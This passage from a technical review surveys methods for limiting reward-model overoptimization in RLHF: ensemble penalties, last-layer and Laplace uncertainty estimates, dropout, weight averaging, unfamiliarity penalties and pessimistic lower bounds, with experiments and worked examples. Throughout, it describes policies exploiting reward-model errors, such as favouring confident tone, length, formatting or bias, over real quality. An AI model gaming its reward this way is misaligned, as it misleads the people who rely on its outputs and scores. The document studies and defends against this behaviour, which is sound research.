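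Six further experiments used larger policies, of up to 7 billion parameters. Gemini or DeepSeek models gave a range of plausible scores for each text. Training used a random score from the range, and evaluation used the midpoint. The risk of ending below the starting policy fell in all six experiments, from 29% to 24% in the weakest cases and from 36% to 7% in the strongest. However, the training scores are correct on average for every response, so the experiments test protection against noise but not against responses that the reward model consistently overrates.

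### Retests in 2026

Two groups have since tested ensemble penalties on newer models, with worse results. Both used the ensembles as baselines for other methods they were proposing, so they had less reason to tune the ensembles carefully.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared a single reward model with a penalized ensemble of three smaller ones. They trained policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families to summarize Reddit posts and to follow instructions from AlpacaFarm, which Coste and colleagues also used. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response, before and after training.

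| Task and policy | Before training | Single reward model | Penalized ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

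On the instructions, training on a single reward model made the policies worse than they were at the start. The ensemble prevented this but produced no clear gain. On the summaries, the ensemble did worse than the single reward model in all four cases.

In the first row, the policy's win rate started at 15.7% and ended at 6.1%, which means that the policy exploited the ensemble in spite of the penalty. An overly cautious penalty would have left the win rate near where it started. The policy trained with the single reward model also exploited it, and its win rate reached about 56% during training before falling to 21%.

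The small size of the members does not explain the result in the first row. When Ono and colleagues repeated that run with three reward models as large as the single one, the win rate was 5.9%. The number of members may matter more, since Coste and colleagues also found three to be too few. Tuning may also have contributed. Ono and colleagues chose settings for every method by gold win rate and list the ranges they searched for the other methods, but they list no range of penalty weights for the ensemble.

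Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 policy with 0.5 billion parameters and measured the highest gold reward it reached during training, averaged over five seeds. With a single reward model, the peak was 1.20 or 1.27, depending on the reinforcement learning algorithm. It was 0.94 with the mean of an ensemble and 1.00 with a variance penalty. The penalty again did slightly better than the mean, but both peaked lower than a single model. The peak doesn't measure how far the reward falls afterwards, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that penalties limit overoptimization. But it conflicts with the claim of Coste and colleagues that the protection doesn't reduce performance.

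The 2026 policies are newer than those in the original experiments but no larger, and all are far smaller than the models companies now sell. None of these studies tested whether the penalties would help in training a model that large.

### Who labelled the data and who judged the result

Most of these experiments used no human preferences. The next table shows where the training labels came from and which model evaluated the final policy.

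| Experiment | Source of the preference labels | Judge of the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | 7B gold model | The same model |
| Zhai and colleagues, summaries | 6B gold model | The same model |
| Zhai and colleagues, questions | People | 3B reward model |
| Banerjee and colleagues, GPT-2 | Mixture of people and AI models | 8B reward model |
| Ono and colleagues, smaller policies | 8B gold model | The same model |
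| Ono and colleagues, larger policies | GPT-4.1 Nano | The same model |

When the same gold model labels the proxies' training data and evaluates the policy, the evaluation can't reveal the gold model's errors. For example, if the gold model overrates answers that sound confident, proxies trained on its labels will too. The policy then learns to sound confident, and the gold model scores this as an improvement. The ensemble therefore appears to prevent exploitation even though the policy is exploiting an error shared by the proxies and the gold model.

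The artificial label noise also favours ensembles. With a random quarter of the labels flipped, the better response is still labelled the winner 75% of the time, and no particular kind of response benefits. The errors come largely from how each member happens to fit the flipped labels, and averaging or a penalty can reduce them. People also make systematic mistakes, such as favouring long answers, and all five members would learn those.

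The one experiment in the table with purely human labels has a different weakness. Its judge was smaller than the reward model under test, and the judge's developers had trained it partly on the same human preference data, Anthropic's dataset of conversations with an assistant, so any quirk of those annotators could have influenced both models. Wang and colleagues also used a separate judge, but their judge and proxy both came from the DeBERTa-v3 family of pretrained models.

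Ono and colleagues checked their results with an unrelated judge, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which evaluated the 1-billion-parameter policies on summaries. The single reward model's policy had a win rate of 13.3% under Gemma 3, compared with 21.0% under the gold model, and the ensemble's policy had 3.5%, compared with 6.1%. The methods ranked the same, so the ensemble's failure on summaries was not peculiar to one gold model. None of these studies had people judge the final policies. Eisenstein and colleagues trained ensembles on human preference data and found that reward hacking became less severe but did not go away.

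## Cheaper estimates of a reward model's uncertainty

An ensemble of five full reward models takes five times as much training as one, and all five must stay in memory while the policy trains. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) reports that even three full models were too many to run during reinforcement learning. A developer with a fixed budget could use smaller reward models, but they are usually less accurate.

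In most reward models, a large network turns the prompt x and response y into a list of numbers, or features, e(x, y). A last layer then takes a weighted sum of these features, so the score is r = φᵀe, where φ is the list of weights. Methods that need less compute than an ensemble treat some part of this model as uncertain and the rest as correct, so mistakes in the rest cannot raise the uncertainty estimate.

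### Several heads on one network

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter network with three linear heads, or last layers, and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. They trained the network together with its heads, whereas Banerjee and colleagues froze their network before training its heads. The three heads led to about the same gold reward as three full models, and both did better than a single reward model, with which gold reward rose and then fell. Each of the three full models needed three passes over the data, while the shared network needed one, so the full ensemble took about nine times as much training.

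In the best-of-n experiments in *Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, three adapters on a shared model performed as well as three full models, but three linear heads performed worse.

The variance of linear heads' scores on a response is eᵀSe, where e is the response's feature vector and S is the covariance matrix of the heads' weights. The weights of three heads can differ in at most two independent directions, while a typical network has thousands of features, so the heads agree completely on a response that is unusual only in other directions. S may also reflect the heads' random starting weights more than the data, as it may have for Banerjee and colleagues.

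### A formula for the last layer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, replace S with a matrix computed from the training data, so they need no extra heads. They combine the features of every response in the preference data into

M = κI + Σ eeᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and κ is a small constant that makes M invertible. The estimated uncertainty of a new response is

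u = b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where b sets the scale. This is small if many training responses had similar combinations of features. The inverse has to be computed only once. After that, each response with d features needs about d² multiplications, which is very little work compared with running the network.

Suppose a reward model has two features, length and useful content. In each of 50 training pairs, people preferred a response with features (1, 1) to one with features (0, 0). With κ = 1,

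M = [[51, 50], [50, 51]] and M⁻¹ = (1/101) · [[51, −50], [−50, 51]].

Length and content always appeared together, so the comparisons can't show which of them people liked. Suppose the reward model gives each a weight of 2. The last column of the table subtracts the uncertainty with b = 2.

| Response | Features | Score | √(eᵀM⁻¹e) | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | (1, 1) | 4 | 0.14 | 3.7 |
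| Same length, no content | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.71 | 0.6 |
| Five times as long, no content | (5, 0) | 10 | 3.55 | 2.9 |
| Five times as long, five times the content | (5, 5) | 20 | 0.70 | 18.6 |

Without the penalty, the long empty answer scores 10 and the ordinary good one scores 4. The penalty lowers these scores to 2.9 and 3.7, so the good answer ranks higher. The long answer with matching content keeps nearly all of its score, because it extends a combination of length and content that the data supports.

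One weakness of M is that it counts individual responses, while comparisons carry information only about the differences between them. If every response in the training data is polite, the comparisons don't show how much people value politeness. But with 100 polite responses, κ = 1 and b = 1, the formula gives politeness an uncertainty of only 0.1. A matrix built from the differences within each pair would give it an uncertainty of 1, the same as with no data. *RewardUQ* tests a method that uses these differences.

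Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for an infinitely wide network, the true reward very likely differs from the learned score by at most u plus a constant. They drop the constant when comparing responses because it is the same for all of them. But the constant is only an upper bound on the error that the last layer can't account for. The actual error can be near zero for one response and near the bound for another, and u doesn't reflect this difference.

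In their experiments, they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, with a 13-billion-parameter gold model. The last-layer estimate rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. The disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models was less reliable. On summaries it did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five models did not fix this.

They then trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies using GPT-4 and human labelling. Some policies used an ordinary penalty on each response. Others used their own method, AdvPO, in which an adversary chooses the single set of last-layer weights, within the range the data allows, that is worst on average for the policy's responses. This is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately, because separate penalties can treat length as overrated in one response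 and underrated in the next. AdvPO also measures the policy's reward relative to that of reference responses, such as good answers written by people.

| Comparison | Dialogue: wins / losses | Summaries: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer penalty vs no penalty | 33.5% / 27.0% | 50% / 30% |
| Last-layer penalty vs penalty from three 3B models | 39.5% / 31.0% | 64% / 26% |
| AdvPO vs last-layer penalty | 36.0% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
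| AdvPO vs AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

The lightweight estimate did better in the first two rows, although the ensemble in the second row had only three small members. Much of AdvPO's advantage on summaries probably comes from the reference responses, since removing them lowered its performance by about as much as the gap between AdvPO and ordinary training (75% to 18%).

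### Uncertainty about adapter weights

The layers below a reward model's last layer also learn from preferences. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) estimate the uncertainty in the weights of a low-rank adapter, which affects those layers too.

They train one reward model with one adapter in the usual way and then apply the Laplace approximation. This treats the trained weights as the peak of a bell-shaped distribution and uses the curvature of the training objective to estimate its width. If a small change in a weight would spoil the fit to the data, the data determines that weight well. If the change would hardly matter, the weight could easily have been different. The result is a covariance matrix Σ for the adapter weights, and the variance of a response's score is

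Λ = gᵀΣg,

where g lists how much the score would change if each adapter weight moved slightly. For a linear last layer alone, g is just e, so the formula has the same form as the one for heads. The penalized score subtracts a multiple of Λ or of its square root.

The Laplace approximation takes no extra training runs, but it needs a gradient as well as a score for each response. A full Σ for a million adapter weights would have a trillion entries, so it has to be approximated in practice. The estimate also describes only the neighbourhood of one trained solution, so it misses differences between distant solutions that an ensemble trained with different random seeds can pick up.

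Yang and colleagues illustrate the danger with the example of a policy that was asked for a company that gives back to its community. After long reinforcement learning, the policy produced repetitive phrases about ensuring compliance and quality, which the proxy scored at 7.1 and the gold model at −0.9. They tested their penalty only in best-of-n, using a 70-million-parameter proxy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. With the single proxy, the gold reward eventually fell. The Laplace penalty improved the results considerably, and the penalty grew as the search went further, as it should. Subtracting the variance worked about as well as subtracting the standard deviation.

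The method can also be combined with an ensemble, but the formula for doing so underestimates the uncertainty. It assumes that the members' errors are independent, so with five equally uncertain members, the variance of the mean is a fifth of one member's variance. If the members all make the same errors, averaging their scores should not reduce the variance at all. The formula also leaves out the disagreement among the members' scores.

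A newer method learns the uncertainty during training instead of adding it afterwards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) makes both the features and the last-layer weights random. Randomness in the features represents ambiguity in people's preferences, and randomness in the weights represents epistemic uncertainty. As in the last-layer formula, the epistemic uncertainty covers only the final step from features to score.

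### Dropout

Dropout sets a random fraction of a network's features to zero. Developers normally use it only during training, to prevent overfitting. If they leave it on and score the same response several times, the scores vary, and their spread can serve as an uncertainty estimate. When dropout affects only the features just before the last layer, the earlier layers have to run only once per response.

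The spread doesn't necessarily measure a lack of data, though. For a linear last layer with dropout rate p, the variance of the score is

p/(1 − p) · Σ φᵢ²eᵢ².

This estimate depends on how much each feature contributes to the score. Two features with equal weights and equal values add the same amount to it, even if one varied in a thousand training pairs and the other in three. More data changes the estimate only by changing the weights.

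### Averaging the weights

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, train several reward models and average their weights to produce a single model. Training takes as much compute as it does for an ensemble, but scoring takes no more than with a single model. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) uses WARM as a baseline and averages six models, as WARM's developers recommend.

Averaging the weights of models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model works because the models are linearly connected, which means that any model whose weights lie on the straight line between theirs also performs well. Averaging unrelated networks usually produces a poor model, because they can store the same feature in different places. *Rewarded soups* (2023) uses linear connectivity to combine models trained on different rewards. It reports that attempts to align the neurons of networks that lack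 this connectivity have had only moderate success.

Ramé and colleagues report that in tests on summaries, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. But WARM produces only one score, so it gives no measure of disagreement to penalize. A developer could keep the original members to measure their disagreement, but would then have to run several models instead of one.

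Averaging the weights of linear heads on the same features gives exactly the mean of their scores, and averaging whole networks with similar weights gives roughly the mean. Like the mean rule, WARM is therefore weak against errors that every member makes. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested this with reward models that all preferred biased responses. During reinforcement learning, the bias grew with WARM, and much faster than with two other methods designed to resist reward hacking. In best-of-n, all three methods amplified the bias almost equally.

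### Confidence far from the training data

A reward model is well calibrated if people choose the response it favours as often as it predicts, for example 80% of the time when it predicts an 80% probability. Researchers usually check this only on comparisons that resemble the training data.

In the two-feature example, an extra unit of length adds 2 points, which implies that people will prefer the longer answer 88% of the time. That could be accurate for answers of ordinary length. But the same weight implies that people will prefer an answer five units longer 99.995% of the time, although nobody has compared answers that long.

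An uncertainty estimate is distance-aware if it rises as responses move away from the training data. The last-layer formula is distance-aware in feature space. If all of a response's features become five times as large, u also becomes five times as large. The estimates from linear heads and dropout grow too, but their rate of growth depends on the spread of the heads or the size of the weights. In the last-layer formula, the rate depends on how much training data lies in the direction of the response's features.

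However, two different texts can have the same features. If the network gives identical features to an answer that puts Seattle's airport 14 miles from the city and one that puts it 70 miles away, any method that uses only those features will give both answers the same score and the same uncertainty. The adapter method might distinguish the answers if they differ in the lower layers, but it cannot represent a difference that is absent from every layer.

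How often this happens is unclear. Zhang and colleagues argue that pretrained networks have rich features and that most of the unreliability comes from the last layer. They cite studies in which retraining only the last layer, on data without a misleading pattern, made networks much less dependent on that pattern. This suggests that a reward model's features often already contain the information needed to correct it. But preference training also changes the features, and nothing in its objective preserves those that don't help predict the annotators' choices.

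### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure unfamiliarity more directly. They train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the features from the reward model's tenth layer. The predictor trains only on typical responses, so its predictions should be worse on unusual ones. They use its squared error as the penalty. Researchers have long used this kind of error as a bonus to encourage exploration in reinforcement learning, and the "caution" method reverses the sign.

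Training the predictor requires prompts and sampled responses but no preference labels. Yu and colleagues used up to 5,000 examples. The prompts were training problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated the responses. Computing the penalty for a response takes about as much computation as scoring it.

They tested the method with best-of-n sampling on GSM8K, the harder problems in MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. They used the same predictor for all three. The table shows the highest accuracy at any n up to 512, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

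| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented nearly all of the decline and raised the peak. But using the reward model with the penalty improved final GSM8K accuracy by less than one point over the penalty alone. On the other two benchmarks, adding the reward model made the results worse.

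On BigBench-Hard, accuracy fell to a tenth of its peak as n grew. If the reward model's scores had been pure noise, accuracy would have stayed about the same, so the reward model was favoring wrong answers. An uncertainty penalty can't produce a good ranking if the reward model's own ranking is bad. Here the penalty reduced the damage, but ignoring the reward model entirely worked best.

The 22.1% also doesn't show that the penalty can recognize correct reasoning. The penalty alone selects the response that most resembles typical answers to GSM8K problems, and some of its benefit comes from formatting. The GSM8K prompt asks for the final number in a particular format, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty filters out responses that don't follow it. In one of their examples, the response that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 had both a wrong answer and the wrong format,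 and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. Many BigBench-Hard questions are multiple-choice, so random guessing should do better than 1.7%. The reward model therefore probably chose many responses from which the grader could not extract an answer. The experiments don't measure how much of the gain comes from better formatting and how much from better reasoning.

The penalty also had to be strong. At n = 512, accuracy on GSM8K was 72.5% with λ = 0.2 and 81.0% with λ = 0.8. λ appears to be the penalty's share of the total weight, since λ = 1 means the penalty alone, so λ = 0.8 would give the penalty four times the weight of the reward model. The paper's text gives λ as 0.2 and its list of settings gives 0.8, but only 0.8 fits the main result.

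More accurate predictors were worse at detecting unusual responses. Simplified predictors had about twice the error of predictors with the reward model's own architecture, but led to a final accuracy of 81.3 to 82.2%, compared with 78.4 to 80.2%. The more powerful predictors also reproduced the features of unusual responses well, so their error was less useful for detecting those responses. The choice of features also affected final accuracy, which was at best 74.9% when the predictor learned the outputs of a random network instead.

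The predictor is trained on the policy's responses, not on the reward model's preference data. Its error therefore measures how unusual a response is for the policy rather than how uncertain the reward model's score is. The penalty would be small for a common type of response that no annotator had compared, and it could be large for an unusually good solution.

### Comparing the estimates

*RewardUQ* compares four methods under the same conditions:

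- 20 small neural networks as heads on a frozen network
- 8 low-rank adapters
- dropout with 20 random masks, in a language model trained directly on preferences
- a Bayesian linear head, which uses the last-layer formula with differences between responses

The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each and tested it on RewardBench, a set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning. They started from either general Qwen3 language models or Skywork models, which are Qwen3 models already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons.

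They measured calibration in two ways. Expected calibration error groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the actual frequency. For example, if people agree with a group of 80% predictions only 70% of the time, the gap is 0.1. The other measure applies to the upper and lower bounds that each method puts on a probability. It counts only how far the actual frequency falls outside those bounds, so very wide bounds would get a perfect score even though they are useless.

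To account for this, the researchers also ranked the methods by how often they were confident and right. A method counts as confident about a pair if the score ranges it gives the two responses don't overlap. With T correct and F incorrect predictions, of which C_T and C_F are confident, the ranking score is

C_T/(T + 0.2F) − C_F/(F + 0.2T).

For example, a method that orders 80 of 100 pairs correctly, 60 of them confidently, and makes 5 confident mistakes would score 60/84 − 5/36, or about 0.58.

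The Bayesian linear head ranked highest in most settings, but the small neural heads beat it on one of the three datasets. The methods had similar calibration in the two cases the researchers examined closely, with calibration errors below 0.1 and bound errors below 0.01.

The starting model made a larger difference. The two methods that keep the network frozen did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. When they started from a general language model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the features to the task. Most earlier studies started from general models, so *RewardUQ* suggests those studies could have got better results with the same methods. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

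Starting from a reward model, however, can leave its existing errors out of the uncertainty estimate. The frozen methods calculate uncertainty only from the new preference data. If the network learned a mistaken preference from the earlier 26 million comparisons, that mistake reaches every head through the features, which are assumed to be correct when uncertainty is calculated.

The researchers chose not to test the estimates in reinforcement learning so they could study their quality separately. But optimization searches for responses that a particular reward model overrates, and the RewardBench responses were not chosen through such a search. A method could therefore rank first in this comparison and still assign low uncertainty to the responses that a policy learns to exploit.

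## What a pessimistic lower bound guarantees and what it costs

### The proof in three steps

If the penalty is large enough, a policy's penalized score never exceeds its true reward. The score is then a pessimistic lower bound, and maximizing it comes with a guarantee. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) gives a short proof for learners that must choose a policy using a fixed dataset.

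Let V(π) be the true expected reward of a policy π, and V̂(π) a lower bound on V(π). Let π̂ be the policy with the highest lower bound, and π* the policy with the highest true expected reward.

1. V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂), because the lower bound never exceeds the truth.
2. V̂(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*), because π̂ maximizes V̂.
3. Together these give V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*), and therefore

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − V̂(π*).

The left side is the loss from choosing π̂ instead of the best policy. The right side is the gap between the true value and the lower bound, measured only at the best policy. The lower bound can therefore be far too low for any number of bad policies without weakening the guarantee. The proof also works with any other policy in place of π*, so if the data cover a good but suboptimal policy well, the learner will do nearly as well as that policy.

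An unpenalized score usually breaks step 1, because maximization favours policies that the score overrates.

### Three actions with unequal data

Suppose a learner must choose one of three actions using past observations of their rewards, and each observation has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The lower bound for each action is its average observed reward minus two standard errors.

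| Action | True reward | Observations | Average observed | Standard error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.5 | 25 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.0 | 1 | 1.30 | 1.0 | −0.70 |

Choosing the highest average selects C and loses 0.8, whereas choosing the highest lower bound selects A and loses nothing. The proof guaranteed that the lower-bound rule would lose at most 0.8 − 0.55 = 0.25. Across many fresh datasets, C would have a higher average than A in 21% of them, but a higher lower bound in only about 0.5%.

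The guarantee depends on how often the data include A. With 10,000 observations of A, the loss would be at most 0.04, even if C still had only one.

The lower bound must hold for whichever action the learner chooses, so in practice it must hold for every action at once. A bound set two standard errors below the estimate holds for any one action 97.7% of the time, and for all three about 93% of the time. With a million actions, the margin would have to be about 5.3 standard errors for a 95% chance that every bound holds.

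### Sequences of decisions

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the argument to value functions. Their method starts at the last of H steps and works backwards. At each step it predicts the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state, subtracts a penalty, and picks the action with the highest result. For a state s and action a with features e(s, a), the penalty is

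Γ(s, a) = b · √(e(s, a)ᵀM⁻¹e(s, a)).

This is the last-layer formula that Zhang and colleagues later used for reward models, with the same M and b. If Γ is at least as large as the prediction error at every state and action, then

loss ≤ 2 · (the total Γ that the best policy would meet, on average, over the H steps).

The factor of 2 is there because a prediction may already be too low by Γ before the method subtracts another Γ.

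The sum runs only over states and actions that the best policy visits. A chess program learning from recorded games would need enough examples of good play, but not of every possible blunder. Earlier theory generally required data on all states and actions. Jin and colleagues show that when the data cover the best policy well, the bound on the loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recorded sequences, so four times as many sequences halve the bound. They also prove that no method can do much better in their setting, where rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

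The proof requires a very large penalty. It sets b to an unspecified constant times dH√log(2dHn/δ), where d is the number of features, n the number of recorded sequences, H the number of decisions in each sequence and δ the allowed chance of failure. If the constant is 1, there is a single decision, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model has 1,000 features, then reducing the penalty to 0.1 for one direction in feature space would take about 3 billion observations in that direction. Developers therefore choose a far smaller b by trial and error or use an ensemble's lowest score instead, and the proof doesn't cover either method.

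### Lower bounds from comparisons

Human comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the method needs a change before it can use them. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. They fit the weights in the usual way and then form a confidence set, which contains every set of weights that the data do not rule out. A policy's pessimistic value is the lowest average reward that any weights in the set would give it:

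V̂(π) = φᵀ(ē − v) − b · √((ē − v)ᵀM⁻¹(ē − v)).

Here φ is the list of fitted weights, ē is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, and v is a fixed reference vector. M now sums over the differences between the two responses in each pair. Suppose the only two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first feature, so without v the uncertainty could be arbitrarily large. With v = (1, 0), the first feature cancels and the uncertainty is at most 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

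As in AdvPO, the penalty applies to the policy's average features, not to each response separately. Li and colleagues show that this penalty is never larger than the average of the penalties for individual responses.

Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four actions in which the ordinary reward model leads to an expected loss of at least 0.1, no matter how many comparisons it learns from, while the pessimistic method's loss shrinks toward zero as comparisons are added. The ordinary model's loss can stay that high only if the extra comparisons leave some action poorly covered. For example, if an action appears in only one comparison and wins, training raises its score as far as the model allows, because a higher score makes that win more probable under the Bradley-Terry formula.

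Comparisons also give little information about large differences in quality. If people nearly always prefer one response, more comparisons barely narrow down how much better it is. When the largest possible score rises from 1 to 5, the main term in the bound grows about 30-fold.

The method can't be used directly on a neural network that learns its own features. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty as a rough substitute, though Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like early stopping.

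### Limiting how far rare responses can rise

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) develops a form of pessimism that needs no separate uncertainty estimate. The paper assumes that the reward model's mean squared error is small on the reference policy's responses, which still allows very large errors on rare responses.

Suppose one response in 10,000 is worthless, but the reward model gives it the maximum score of 1. The model scores every other response correctly, half of them at 0.8 and half at 0.4. Its mean squared error is only 0.0001. The table shows how often different methods would return the worthless response.

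| Method | Chance of the worthless response |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.01% |
| Best-of-n, n = 100 | 1% |
| Best-of-n, n = 10,000 | 63% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.02 | 82% |
| χ² penalty, β = 0.02 | 0.12% |

The last row is the distribution that Huang and colleagues use. It replaces the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which charges much more for making a rare response common. The best policy is then

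π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max(0, (r(x, y) − t(x))/β),

where t(x) is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's multiplier grows in a straight line with its score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. In the example, t is 0.76, so the good responses become 2 times as likely, the worthless one 12 times as likely, and the mediocre ones disappear. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 would also be safe here, but Huang and colleagues cite earlier work proving that in some problems no value of β gives the KL penalty the same guarantee.

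The method samples from this distribution by first drawing n responses and using their scores to estimate t. It then draws more responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier. Once n is large enough for a given β, increasing it further doesn't weaken the guarantee.

The guaranteed limit on the loss depends on how well the reference policy covers good responses. If the best policy always gives one particular response, and the reference policy gives it one time in 50, the coverage coefficient C is 50. With a root-mean-square reward error of ε and the right β, the pessimistic method loses at most a constant times ε√C. No method can guarantee a loss below a quarter of ε√C in every case. The loss from best-of-n can grow roughly as ε√n, and even with the best n, its worst-case loss shrinks only as ε^(2/3). Ignoring constants, an ε of 0.001 gives a worst-case loss of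 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the pessimistic method.

The right β depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know. In tests on GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while the pessimistic method's did not fall. The theory guarantees only a minimum, so in general a policy that starts above that minimum can still get worse.

### Pessimism without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without first training a reward model. It relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which implies r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a constant for each prompt. The policy's probabilities therefore act as scores, which can be wrong in the same way as a reward model's scores.

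Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, apply the minimum rule to these scores. They split the preference data into L separate parts and train one policy on each, using low-rank adapters. They rescale the policies' probabilities so that the implied scores share a common zero, then sample responses in proportion to the lowest rescaled probability any policy assigns. In the exact version, one policy proposes a response, and the method accepts it less often the further another policy's rescaled probability for it falls below the proposer's.

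The number of policies needed, L, depends on the number of possible responses. If errors are independent and equally likely to be high or low, five policies all overrate a given response about 3% of the time. Among 1,000 responses, even the lowest of the five estimates would be too high for about 31. Under the theorem, L must therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of responses. With a 5% chance of failure, one prompt and ten possible responses, the required number is 27 policies. For responses of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, it is about 7,600.

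The experiments mostly needed ensembles of two or three policies. Larger ensembles did worse with the 7-billion-parameter models, because each policy had less data. Barla and colleagues compared each trained model with its starting model on AlpacaEval 2, a set of instructions. Ordinary DPO improved for a few epochs and then declined sharply, while the pessimistic version improved and levelled off. At their best epochs, the pessimistic version had a win rate of 76.1% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and two earlier pessimistic methods had 70.7% and 69.7%. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the rates were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%.

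These are good results, but the theorem doesn't explain them. It covers only a table with a separate entry for each prompt-response pair, where errors come from having too few noisy labels for an entry. In a language model, training on one response also affects others, and Barla and colleagues leave that case open.

### When the features omit something

These guarantees all assume that the lower bound is valid. For the linear methods, this means that some weights give the true reward and that the confidence set contains them. If the features omit something that affects the reward, no weights give the true reward, and collecting more data makes the problem harder to notice.

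Suppose the true reward depends only on accuracy, at 2 points per unit. In 10,000 training pairs, the preferred response was accurate and confident in tone, and the rejected one was neither. The reward model has a feature for tone but none for accuracy, so it learns to give 2 points per unit of tone. The policy can choose between an accurate answer with a tone of 1 and an inaccurate answer with a tone of 1.5. The penalty uses b = 2.

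| Answer | True reward | Lower bound, tone only | Lower bound, tone and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, tone 1 | 2 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Inaccurate, tone 1.5 | 0 | 2.97 | −0.62 |

With tone as the only feature, the policy chooses the inaccurate answer and loses 2 points. Step 1 of the proof is false here because the supposed lower bound of 2.97 is above the true value of 0, so the guarantee of a loss of at most 0.02 does not hold. A million pairs would shrink the penalty further but leave the error unchanged.

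The last column adds accuracy as a feature. The data can't separate tone from accuracy, as with length and content in the earlier example, so the model gives each 1 point. But the formula now assigns a large uncertainty to tone without accuracy, and the policy chooses correctly.

A developer who knew that omitted features never cause an error of more than m could restore the guarantee by subtracting m from every score. But this wouldn't change which answer scores highest. In the example, m would have to be at least 3 for the guarantee to hold for the inaccurate answer, and the guarantee would then be too weak to rule out the bad choice.

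### Good outputs that the data do not support

Even a valid lower bound can lead the learner to choose a worse action. Suppose action C in the earlier example had a true reward of 2.0 instead of 0, and its one observation was still 1.30. The learner would still choose A, losing 1.2 points. The guarantee holds but is weak, since it allows a loss of up to 2.0 − (−0.70) = 2.7. No rule could choose correctly both when C's true reward is 0 and when it is 2.0, because the data are the same.

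The χ² method has the same limitation. If the one response in 10,000 were a proof that deserved its score of 1, the method would still return it only 0.12% of the time. This limitation matters most when optimization is meant to find responses better than those the reference policy normally produces.

### Minimizing regret instead of the worst case

Wang and colleagues argue that part of this caution is unnecessary, because maximizing the worst-case reward protects a policy against scenarios in which every available policy would do badly. They instead minimize the worst-case regret, where regret is how much less the chosen policy earns than the best policy would have earned under the same true reward.

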